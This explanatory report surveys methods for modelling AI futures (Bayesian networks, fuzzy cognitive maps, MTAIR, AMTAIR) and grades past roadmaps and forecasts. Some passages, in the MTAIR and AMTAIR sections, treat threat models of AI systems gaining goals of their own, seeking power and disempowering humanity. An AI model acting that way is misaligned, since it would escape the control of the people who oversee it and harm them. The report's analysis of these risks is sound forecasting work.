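Changing the numbers doesn't test whether the arrows are right. The network has no arrow from V to E, although reciprocal visits would also need inspection methods that work. Suppose the group adds that arrow, and the chance of reaching E without an agreement becomes 10 percent with V and 2 percent without V. P(E) barely changes, from 0.163 to 0.165, but V now raises the probability of E by 23 points instead of 17. A group that looked only at P(E) wouldn't notice that the arrow had been missing.

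On a map with a hundred boxes, exact calculation can become impractical. The usual alternative is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random outcome for each event in turn, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often E occurs. Each run is also the outline of a scenario. The group could pick a few surprising ones, such as a future with V, no laws, no agreement and E, and try to write them as stories.

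### When effects feed back

Giving each event a date removes loops, but it can make a model very large. If trust, visits and secrecy all influence one another every year, the group needs 27 boxes, each with its own table, to cover the nine years from 2027 to 2035.

A fuzzy cognitive map keeps the loops. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, it is a computable version of the cognitive map, a diagram of causal beliefs that Robert Axelrod introduced to social science in the 1970s. Each concept on the map has a level, usually between 0 and 1, and each arrow has a weight between −1 and 1. A common rule for updating the levels is:

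xᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xⱼ(t)), where f(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λz))

Here xⱼ(t) is the level of concept j at step t, and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the arrow from j to i. To update a concept, the modeller multiplies each cause's level by the weight of its arrow, adds the results and uses f to convert the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The constant λ sets how sharply f responds. Some versions also add the concept's own previous level to the sum.

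Suppose visits raise trust (0.6) and secrecy lowers it (−0.7), while trust increases visits (0.8) and reduces secrecy (−0.5). If everything starts at 0.5 and λ is 1, the next level of trust is f(0.6 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5) = f(−0.05), or about 0.49. The group repeats the update until the levels stop changing. To model one government suspending visits, it can then hold visits at zero and run the map again.

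| Final level | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, with visits free to change | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Trust, with visits suspended | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Secrecy, with visits free to change | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Secrecy, with visits suspended | 0.45 | 0.39 |

These levels are not probabilities. A trust level of 0.73 doesn't mean that the governments trust each other in 73 percent of futures. The level is 0.73 instead of 0.51 only because the modeller chose a steeper curve. With this f, a concept that nothing influences settles at 0.5, whatever it stands for. The steps also have no fixed length, so the map can't be used to predict when trust will collapse.

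The direction of the changes is more informative. For both values of λ, suspending visits lowers trust and increases secrecy. A group can use a fuzzy cognitive map to find side effects like these, then estimate the probabilities of the important ones separately. Gruetzemacher and Paradice value the method mainly because it can combine experts' opinions with technical and economic indicators. They also think it can produce quantitative forecasts, but that would require tying the levels to measurable quantities.

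### MTAIR: a model of a disagreement

The largest attempt to build a structured model of AI futures is probably the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR. It began from a diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah that showed where people who worry about AI disagree. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory provided its first funding, which lasted a year, and people from outside the laboratory volunteered.

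Davidmanheim (2021), in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, presented a preliminary version in eight posts. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model with these parts:

- analogies and general beliefs about intelligence
- the paths and technologies that could lead to high-level machine intelligence
- how quickly its abilities might then grow, and whether progress would be sudden
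- whether trained systems might develop goals of their own
- how safety research could change the earlier answers
- the ways in which people could lose control

An answer in one part of the model affects the other parts. For example, if advanced AI acts as an agent with goals, it is more likely to try to improve itself. If self-improvement is also feasible, progress could be very fast, which changes the risk of catastrophe. Two people who disagree about that risk can follow the model's arrows back and may find that the source of their disagreement is whether AI will act as an agent.

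An arrow from one box to another in MTAIR means that information about the first should change the estimate for the second, whether or not the first causes the second. Human evolution, for example, can be evidence about how hard it is to build intelligent machines, but it doesn't make them any easier to build. This is fine for mapping a debate, but a roadmapper can't simply set one of these boxes to true to see what a policy would do, for the same reason that starting the weekly calls wouldn't bring E closer.

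The team completed the map of the debate and an initial version of the software that could accept probabilities. It didn't finish the other half of the project, which was to get estimates from experts, let users replace them with their own, and compute results such as the chance of a particular catastrophe. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the last of the eight posts, explains that combining experts' estimates into a best guess wouldn't be enough, and that the team first needed to be clearer about what it was asking. It also lists reasons to doubt any result, including biased experts, possibilities nobody has thought of, and mistakes in the model's structure.

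Structure is especially hard to settle because experts may not agree on which arrows to draw. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* ranks questions about new technologies and their effects on society as the least predictable, because experts on these questions disagree about the mechanisms as well as the probabilities. One arms control expert might think that proven inspection methods lead to treaties. Another might think that governments sign first and pay for the methods later, which would reverse the arrow. Averaging the two experts' numbers would fit neither theory. It is better to build both networks and check whether they lead to the same recommendation.

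A group can also ask experts for far fewer estimates by using a conditional tree. The experts choose a few events that would change their minds about the final outcome, then estimate the outcome with and without each one. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of a thesis on automating MTAIR's work, reports that McCaslin and colleagues used this method to find forecasting questions. By their measure, the questions were nine times as informative as those on a standard forecasting platform.

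According to the same chapter, MTAIR interviewed experts for probabilities and found out which ones mattered. The project's own posts describe this as future work, so the chapter seems to present a plan as an achievement. The thesis also estimates, from the team's reports and the complexity of the models, that formalising one argument by hand took 200 to 400 hours of expert time.

### AMTAIR: networks from text

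Meyer's (2025) thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to extract a Bayesian network from an essay or paper. The software cleans up the text, extracts the argument, converts it to a table, builds the network and draws an interactive diagram.

The extraction has two stages. First, a language model (Meyer used GPT-4 and Claude) lists the variables and the causal links between them in a simple text format called ArgDown. A person can check this outline before the second stage, in which the software turns it into questions about probabilities. The language model answers these from the text where it can and otherwise by inference. Meyer calls the result BayesDown.

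Separating the stages was a response to early failures. In the first attempt, about half the variables were subtly wrong, some arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs produced different networks. *Prompt Engineering*, an appendix to the thesis, reports that the models later invented variables to make the argument seem complete and confused evidence with causes. For example, a poll may support the claim that voters want inspections, but it doesn't make them want inspections. Meyer got better results by explaining the purpose of the task and asking the models to reveal the author's reasoning without adding to it.

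The first test was a textbook example in which rain and a sprinkler both make the grass wet, and people rarely run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR drew the right three arrows. However, the results table in the chapter *AMTAIR* swaps two probabilities. It gives the sprinkler a 45 percent chance of being on and the grass a 32 percent chance of being wet, but the other numbers in the table imply 32 percent for the sprinkler and about 45 percent for the grass.

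The harder test was the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that AI systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. AMTAIR turned it into 23 variables linked by 29 arrows within minutes, and generated more than 100 questions about probabilities. In an extract from the result, the chance of disempowerment is 20.8 percent, and catastrophe is 95 percent likely if disempowerment happens and impossible otherwise. These figures imply a chance of catastrophe of about 20 percent (0.95 × 0.208), but the extract gives 5 percent.

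Both mistakes may have the same origin. AMTAIR prompts the language model for the overall probability of each event as well as its probability in each combination of causes. The overall probability can be calculated from the others, so requesting it separately can produce inconsistent answers. For the wet grass, AMTAIR uses ten questions when four would be enough. Asking only the necessary questions and calculating the rest would be safer. Meyer found that the probabilities for each event added up to 1, but this is true of both sets of numbers, so it doesn't reveal either mistake.

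An error like this also affects policy advice. The chapter uses Carlsmith's argument to estimate the effect of requiring developers to get a safety certificate before deploying an AI. In its estimate, the chance that they deploy a misaligned system falls from 70 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. If the starting risk were 20 percent, the same proportional cut would leave a risk of nearly 5 percent, about what the chapter estimates without the policy.

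### How accurate is the extraction?

Another appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, gives figures for AMTAIR and for two people, Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer, who independently turned the same texts into networks by hand:

| Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|
| The two people, main causal links | About 85% overlap |
| The two people, variables | About 70% overlap |
| The two people, probabilities | Correlation of about 0.6 |
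| AMTAIR, structure of well-organised arguments | F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 |
| AMTAIR, probabilities | Within 0.15 of experts' estimates in 70% of cases |
| AMTAIR, informal blog posts compared with papers | About 20% worse |

An F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds. If both shares are 75 percent, a network with 29 arrows has about seven wrong arrows and is missing about seven correct ones. A person would have to check every arrow, but correcting a draft may still be faster than starting from scratch.

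An error of 0.15 can also be large relative to the probability being estimated. In the inspection network, the chance of reaching E without an agreement is 0.05. An extracted value of 0.20 would count as accurate by this standard, but it would raise P(E) from 16 to 28 percent.

It isn't clear how far to trust the figures. The appendix doesn't say how many texts they come from. The chapter on the system has no such measurements and says that comprehensive validation "remains future work". Its summary of results describes what an assessment "would likely reveal". The thesis is also inconsistent about a paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on the risks of present-day AI. The chapter reports that AMTAIR processed this paper in under two minutes, but the appendix *Bucknall Case Study* only predicts how the system would perform on it.

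The two people who worked on that paper by hand spent four to six hours each. They found the same main causes, but the probabilities they assigned differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. The paper contains few numbers, so they had to decide what phrases such as "may intensify" meant. A better language model wouldn't solve this problem, because the numbers aren't in the text. It might make fewer mistakes with the arrows, though. AMTAIR's structural scores are probably out of date, because the models of late 2026 are far better than GPT-4.

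AMTAIR remains a prototype. According to *From Prototype to Platform*, it either extracts a link or omits it, without flagging uncertain extractions. A roadmapping group could work around this by running the extraction several times and first checking the links that appear in only some runs.

### False precision and missing interactions

Many people object to putting numbers on events that have never happened. "P(E) = 0.163" looks like a measurement, but it comes from multiplying guesses. P(E) is about 5 percent if the inspection group moves all five inputs in its earlier table to the low end of their ranges, and about 42 percent if it moves them all to the high end. A more accurate summary would be "perhaps one in six, and we could easily be wrong by a factor of three".

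In the chapter *Discussion*, Meyer replies that people who write "highly likely" already have a rough probability in mind, and that stating it as a number at least lets others challenge it. Modellers can use ranges instead of single values, and often need to know only whether a probability is closer to 0.1 or 0.9. These are good reasons to write numbers down, but they don't show that the computed answer is better than a direct guess. Meyer also writes that early results suggest formal models outperform intuition in complex risk assessment, but doesn't present those results in the chapter.

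A similar argument arose over *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which describes a way to estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The method divides the risk into scenarios and estimates how often attackers try each one, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they would do. Experts judge how much AI changes these factors, and the model combines their answers into an estimate, such as the probability that annual damage exceeds a certain sum. A commenter suspected that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the annual damage would work better. Krys replied that, in the team's experience, experts preferred narrow questions and gave better answers for detailed models.

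Experts may well find narrow questions easier, but many good answers can produce a bad total if the model connects them wrongly. Cyberattacks are common enough for somebody to check the two approaches against what happens, but nobody can do that with E before 2035. The inspection group can, however, ask each member for a direct estimate of E before showing them the model's. If most of them say 40 percent and the model gives 16 percent, either they are too optimistic or the model lacks a route they have in mind, and it is worth finding out which.

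Another objection is that a fixed graph misses interactions. The inspection network treats V and L as independent, but a frightening accident could speed up both the trial and the laws. If each stays as likely as before but they happen together 35 percent of the time instead of 20, P(E) rises from 16 to 19 percent. The group can fix this by adding the accident as a box with arrows to V and L, one of the remedies Meyer suggests for hidden correlations.

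The network's treatment of strategic behaviour is harder to fix. Two governments may negotiate for years, each trying to guess whether the other will cheat, but the network represents this as a single random draw with a 0.6 chance of agreement when both V and L exist. Role-play is a better way to study such negotiations, and several rounds could help the group decide whether 0.6 is reasonable.

The network also contains only boxes that someone has thought of. If the group had built it before working forwards, the group wouldn't have known about the secrecy clause in the American inspection law. Once both countries had passed their laws, the group would have set L to true, raising P(E) from 16 to 24 percent, even though the American law had made an agreement harder to reach.

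## How well have past roadmaps matched events?

Nobody can check most of the inspection group's map before 2030, but enough time has passed to compare several older maps of AI futures with what happened. They are harder to judge than forecasts. If a forecaster gives ten events a 70 percent chance each, about seven should happen. GoodAI put no probabilities on its map of an AI race, so nobody can score it this way.

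Three other questions are fair to ask of any roadmap:

- Did events follow one of its routes?
- Did its branch points turn out to matter?
- Did anyone make a different decision because of it?

A roadmap with enough branches will match almost anything, so a match is impressive only if the roadmap left out many other futures. A branch point can also fail by making no difference to what follows. The inspection group's roadmap has one in 2029, when AI progress may stall. If progress stalls and both governments carry on as before, that branch point was unnecessary. Decisions are the hardest to check, because a good warning can prevent the future it describes. Somebody might read a roadmap that describes a secret race, start counting chips and stop the race, and the roadmap would then look wrong.

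### Thirteen experts and seven milestones

In 2009, 13 researchers held a workshop to map a path from the AI of the time to human-level AGI. The organisers chose people whose main research was on human-level AI, and hoped to produce a series of milestones along a path that everyone accepted. The participants never agreed on a path. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, each argued for the roadmap that suited their own design for an intelligent machine.

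They did produce a chart of seven milestones, each a set of tasks in a particular setting. They placed the milestones using two scales of child development. One followed Jean Piaget's stages of how a child's reasoning develops, and the other followed Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children learn to think largely through other people and their culture. An AI would move across the chart in roughly the way a child develops.

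Ten years later, Gruetzemacher and Paradice estimated that progress in video games called 43.75 percent of the chart into question, and that language models arguably raised the total above half. They probably measured how much of the chart each milestone covered, since 43.75 percent is exactly seven sixteenths, while one milestone out of seven would be only 14 percent. The video game milestone covered every level of development. They warned that it would be extreme to treat these figures as a realistic measure of progress. The game-playing systems of the time mostly learned one game each, whereas the milestone was about games in general.

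Here is a rough reassessment for late 2026:

| Milestone | Level on the 2009 chart | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning video games in general | All levels | Partly reached |
| Learning what children learn in preschool | Lower middle | Bypassed: models know the facts, but nobody taught them through play |
| Understanding scenes and stories | Lower middle to high | Largely reached |
| Reading comprehension | Middle to high | Reached |
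| Learning school subjects | Middle to high, with more use of tools | Reached for written work |
| Wozniak test: making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | High | Unclear, since it takes a capable robot as well as a capable model |
| Nilsson test: doing the jobs that people are paid for | Highest | Reached for some tasks, but not for most jobs |

Video games are still surprisingly hard for general models, including games that many ten-year-olds have finished, such as *Pokémon Red*. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), in which a forecaster checks some predictions about AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the game for the first time in May, after about 112,000 steps.

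The evidence on jobs is mixed. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding product as saying in January that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less capable in messy real work than in tests.

AI has therefore reached much of the chart, but in a strange order. Models could do schoolwork years before one of them finished *Pokémon Red*. Six months after that, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859.

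Child development was also a poor guide to the methods developers would use. They trained models to predict enormous amounts of text instead of raising an AI from infancy, so the models learned what a school library contains before they could navigate a simple virtual town.

The order also depended on cost and revenue, which a chart based on child development doesn't take into account. Kokotajlo had expected that by 2026 AI assistants would play video games with their users. He told Collier (2026), in the interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he hadn't considered how expensive it is for a model to process what is on the screen, or how little extra revenue a company would get from offering this.

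The chart listed several abilities that mattered, and Gruetzemacher and Paradice call it a much better guide to progress than forecasts. But a company that followed it in order would have spent years on toys and games, and there is no sign that the companies behind today's models used it to choose what to build.

### The AI race map after eight years

GoodAI's 2018 map of company C1 got the general situation right: AI companies race each other, do safety work and keep much of their research private. GoodAI also expected developers to start cooperating on safety. In *AI #188*, thezvi reports that technology leaders signed a "morally binding" accord on AI safety at the White House in autumn 2026, and that the accord allowed the AI companies to meet and agree on safety standards. By late November, thezvi expected some joint guardrails. This cooperation is much more limited than GoodAI's "United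 AI", whose members share algorithms, but it resembles the small beginnings that GoodAI imagined.

However, a government gave the companies their go-ahead, and GoodAI's roadmap gave governments little role beyond supporting people who lost their jobs. It left out governments as competitors. Anyone using it to think about the race would have missed the United States' restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which began in 2022, four years after the roadmap came out.

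GoodAI's description also has no branch for a company that finishes a model and then holds it back because it isn't safe enough. C1 becomes anxious about its rivals and deploys too early. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew what would have been GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, despite strong competition. Unlike OpenAI, C1 is the only company with AGI, but the roadmap should still have included this choice.

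Much of the rest is too vague to judge. GoodAI predicted "major societal disruptions" without saying how to measure them, and gave no date for its prediction that machines would do most jobs. Most of the forks also can't be judged yet, because they come after C1 creates AGI.

Someone in late 2026 could find signs of all three scenarios, though they are supposed to be alternatives. The pressure to deploy early fits the dangerous race, the private safety work fits the safety-focused race, and the steady release of more capable products fits the gradual transition. If events match every scenario, it makes little difference which one people think they are in.

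There is also no evidence that the map changed a decision. GoodAI's competition on the AI race produced six winning proposals, but nothing seems to connect the proposals or the map to the White House accord.

### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It has a story for each year from 2022 to 2026. He meant it as a best guess about how events might unfold and didn't expect every detail to come true, but graders can check it sentence by sentence because it has dates.

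An outside evaluator did this for the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The published totals for the last two columns, 8 and 6, are addition errors. The share of correct predictions fell from 78 percent for 2022 to 44 percent for 2024, a decline one would expect as the story moved further from 2021.

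The evaluator scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, so that predicting something unusual counted for more than predicting that "the hype is building". The reported average for correctness is 1.43, although the counts in the table give 1.34. Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

The evaluator spent about an hour on this exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The number of predictions is also a judgement call. When asked to list them, o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, included two that the evaluator had missed.

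Graders can also disagree about the same prediction. Kokotajlo predicted that companies would not train substantially bigger models in 2024. The evaluator considered this one of his most impressive predictions, but Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models that year.

In that interview, Kokotajlo judged that his main success was predicting the order in which technologies would arrive. He had expected models that predict text to become chatbots, then to reason in writing before answering, and then to work as agents. He thinks he was lucky to get the years nearly right.

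Some of his other dates were wrong, either too late or too early. He expected American chip restrictions in 2024 and a good AI player of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in 2022. New chip factories took longer than he expected, so the chip shortage didn't ease in 2024. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots regularly in 2026, and now says the figure is in the billions.

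He also correctly predicted that useful agents would appear in 2025, but he expected companies to create them by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. Companies trained them on maths, coding and web research problems instead. This mistake matters for a roadmap, though not for a forecast, because somebody watching for useful agents would have been looking at the wrong research.

Kokotajlo's biggest miss was propaganda. In his story, AI makes propaganda and censorship so effective that by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West use separate versions of the internet. He says he was probably wrong, but adds that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone realising. This may be true, but a prediction that could come true unnoticed can't be shown to be wrong.

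Kokotajlo's essay may have influenced OpenAI's decision to hire him a year later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors on that scenario, calls the essay a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" and, in reporting the hire, implies that OpenAI had noticed it too.

### Is *AI 2027* on schedule?

*AI 2027* states that its goal was predictive accuracy, and it includes many numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), by the same team, compares actual progress with progress in the scenario for each of the 2025 numbers. A score of 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. The overall score in February 2026 was about 0.65.

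| In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5%, up from 72% |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth this much in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead | The lead was more like 0 to 2 months |
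| AI agents appear, but few people use them regularly | This was about right |

The team also judged most of its qualitative descriptions to be on pace, but some were easy to get right. For example, a passage about the written rules that companies give their models was already true when the team published it.

The close race matters because much of the scenario depends on one company, OpenBrain, being far enough ahead to decide whether to slow down. If its rivals are only weeks behind, its committee has less time to decide at the main fork.

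A different grader could have reached a different total from the same results. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the team averaged within each category first to keep these seven from dominating. A simple average of the 15 gives 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete scores 1.04 against the path that the team's model produced, but 0.66 against the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

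The team also lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping with AI research in early 2025, after a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. This made progress since then look worse compared with the scenario. In a later comment, the AI Futures Project (2026) said the grade was arguably too harsh.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, this would happen between December 2027 and mid-2029. January 2027, for example, was 21 months after publication, and 21 months of the scenario's progress would take 32 months at the slower pace. The team expects computing power to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the period again, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

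All of these scores come from the scenario's own authors. Observer, an outside publication, agreed in April that the scenario was right about the uneven success of agents, which had done much better in coding than in shopping. But for the overall pace, Observer repeated the authors' figure of about two-thirds.

Naam's November 2026 criticism is more independent. Naam argues that, inside OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* implies. The AI Futures Project relies mostly on standardised coding tasks, and Naam on the work that companies do, so both could be right about what they measured. Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable figures.

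Verdicts on a roadmap also depend on when people make them. In November 2025, after Kokotajlo had published longer timelines, Marcus declared in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI wasn't coming in 2027. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

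After another update that autumn, thezvi disagreed with the AI Futures Project in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". An estimate that high would have sounded like a defence of the scenario a year earlier.

### The scenarios nobody remembers

*What 2026 Looks Like* is famous partly because it did well. Suppose 100 people wrote scenarios in 2021, and each had a 5 percent chance of matching events as closely as Kokotajlo did. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. Readers in 2026 would rediscover any successful scenarios, and few would look for the rest.

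Kokotajlo's essay probably began at a workshop where other people also wrote stories about the future of AI. Grading all of those stories would test scenario writing much better than grading his alone, but nobody seems to have done it.

Another possibility, which Thane (2025) raises in a comment, is that the essay described what the best-informed people already expected in 2021. In that case, Kokotajlo would deserve credit for listening to the right people, but the essay's success would be little evidence for the benefits of writing a story year by year.

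*AI 2027* is a better test in this respect, because many people already considered Kokotajlo a good forecaster and were paying attention before anyone knew how the scenario would turn out. A complete failure would have been at least as famous as a success. The scenario's first year was broadly right about the direction of events but too fast about their pace. Much of 2025 was only a few months away when the team published it, which made that year easier to predict.

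Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies overestimated it a little. *AI 2027* overestimated progress too, which was the less common mistake. It is hard to say whether its forecasts were closer than the experts', because nobody has scored all these forecasts on the same questions.

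*AI 2027* can be roughly compared with a forecasting survey on two questions. Both were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Survey respondents expected AI to score 88 percent by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 81 percent. The respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, while *AI 2027*'s figure for OpenAI's revenue was only slightly too low.

### Better records

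That survey is a good model because it collected everyone's answers to the same questions in advance, so nobody could later leave out the people who did badly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* then compared the answers with events.

The State of AI Report (2026) makes about ten predictions every year and grades them all in the next edition. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It grades itself, but readers can see the failures. Its success rate of 48 percent is hard to compare with the 54 percent (19 out of 35) for *What 2026 Looks Like*, because the State of AI Report predicts only one year ahead and nobody has checked whether the two sets of predictions are equally difficult.

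Graders could also state in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which would make it harder to shift their standards later. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this in assessing a well-known 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

None of these records covers routes, branch points or decisions, so a roadmapping group would have to keep some extra ones. The inspection group could start now:

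| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| A dated copy of the whole map, including the routes that seem silly | The map as it stood in December 2026 |
| Each milestone's definition and probability | A 50 percent chance that inspectors find nine out of ten hidden runs in a trial by the end of 2030 |
| The expected order and means | The trial takes place in a third country, before any agreement |
| What should differ after each fork | If AI progress stalls in 2029, inspections matter less to both governments |
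| Decisions that the map changed | The group asked a company to host a trial, and wouldn't have done so otherwise |
| Who will grade the map, and when | Someone outside the group, in January 2031 |

The entry on decisions needs to be written when the decisions are made, because people easily convince themselves later that a map influenced them, or that they would have done the same thing without it.

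Even with good records, one map gives little evidence of whether roadmappers have any skill. The Brier score, a common way to score probabilities, averages the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. In its original model, the inspection group gave proven inspection methods (V) a 50 percent chance by 2030 and national inspection laws (L) 40 percent. If V happens and L doesn't, the group scores (0.5² + 0.4²) / 2 = 0.205. If L happens and V doesn't, it scores (0.5² + 0.6²) / 2 = 0.305. Whether the group does better or worse than always saying 50 percent therefore depends only on L. Measuring roadmappers' skill would take dozens of maps, including those that turned out badly.
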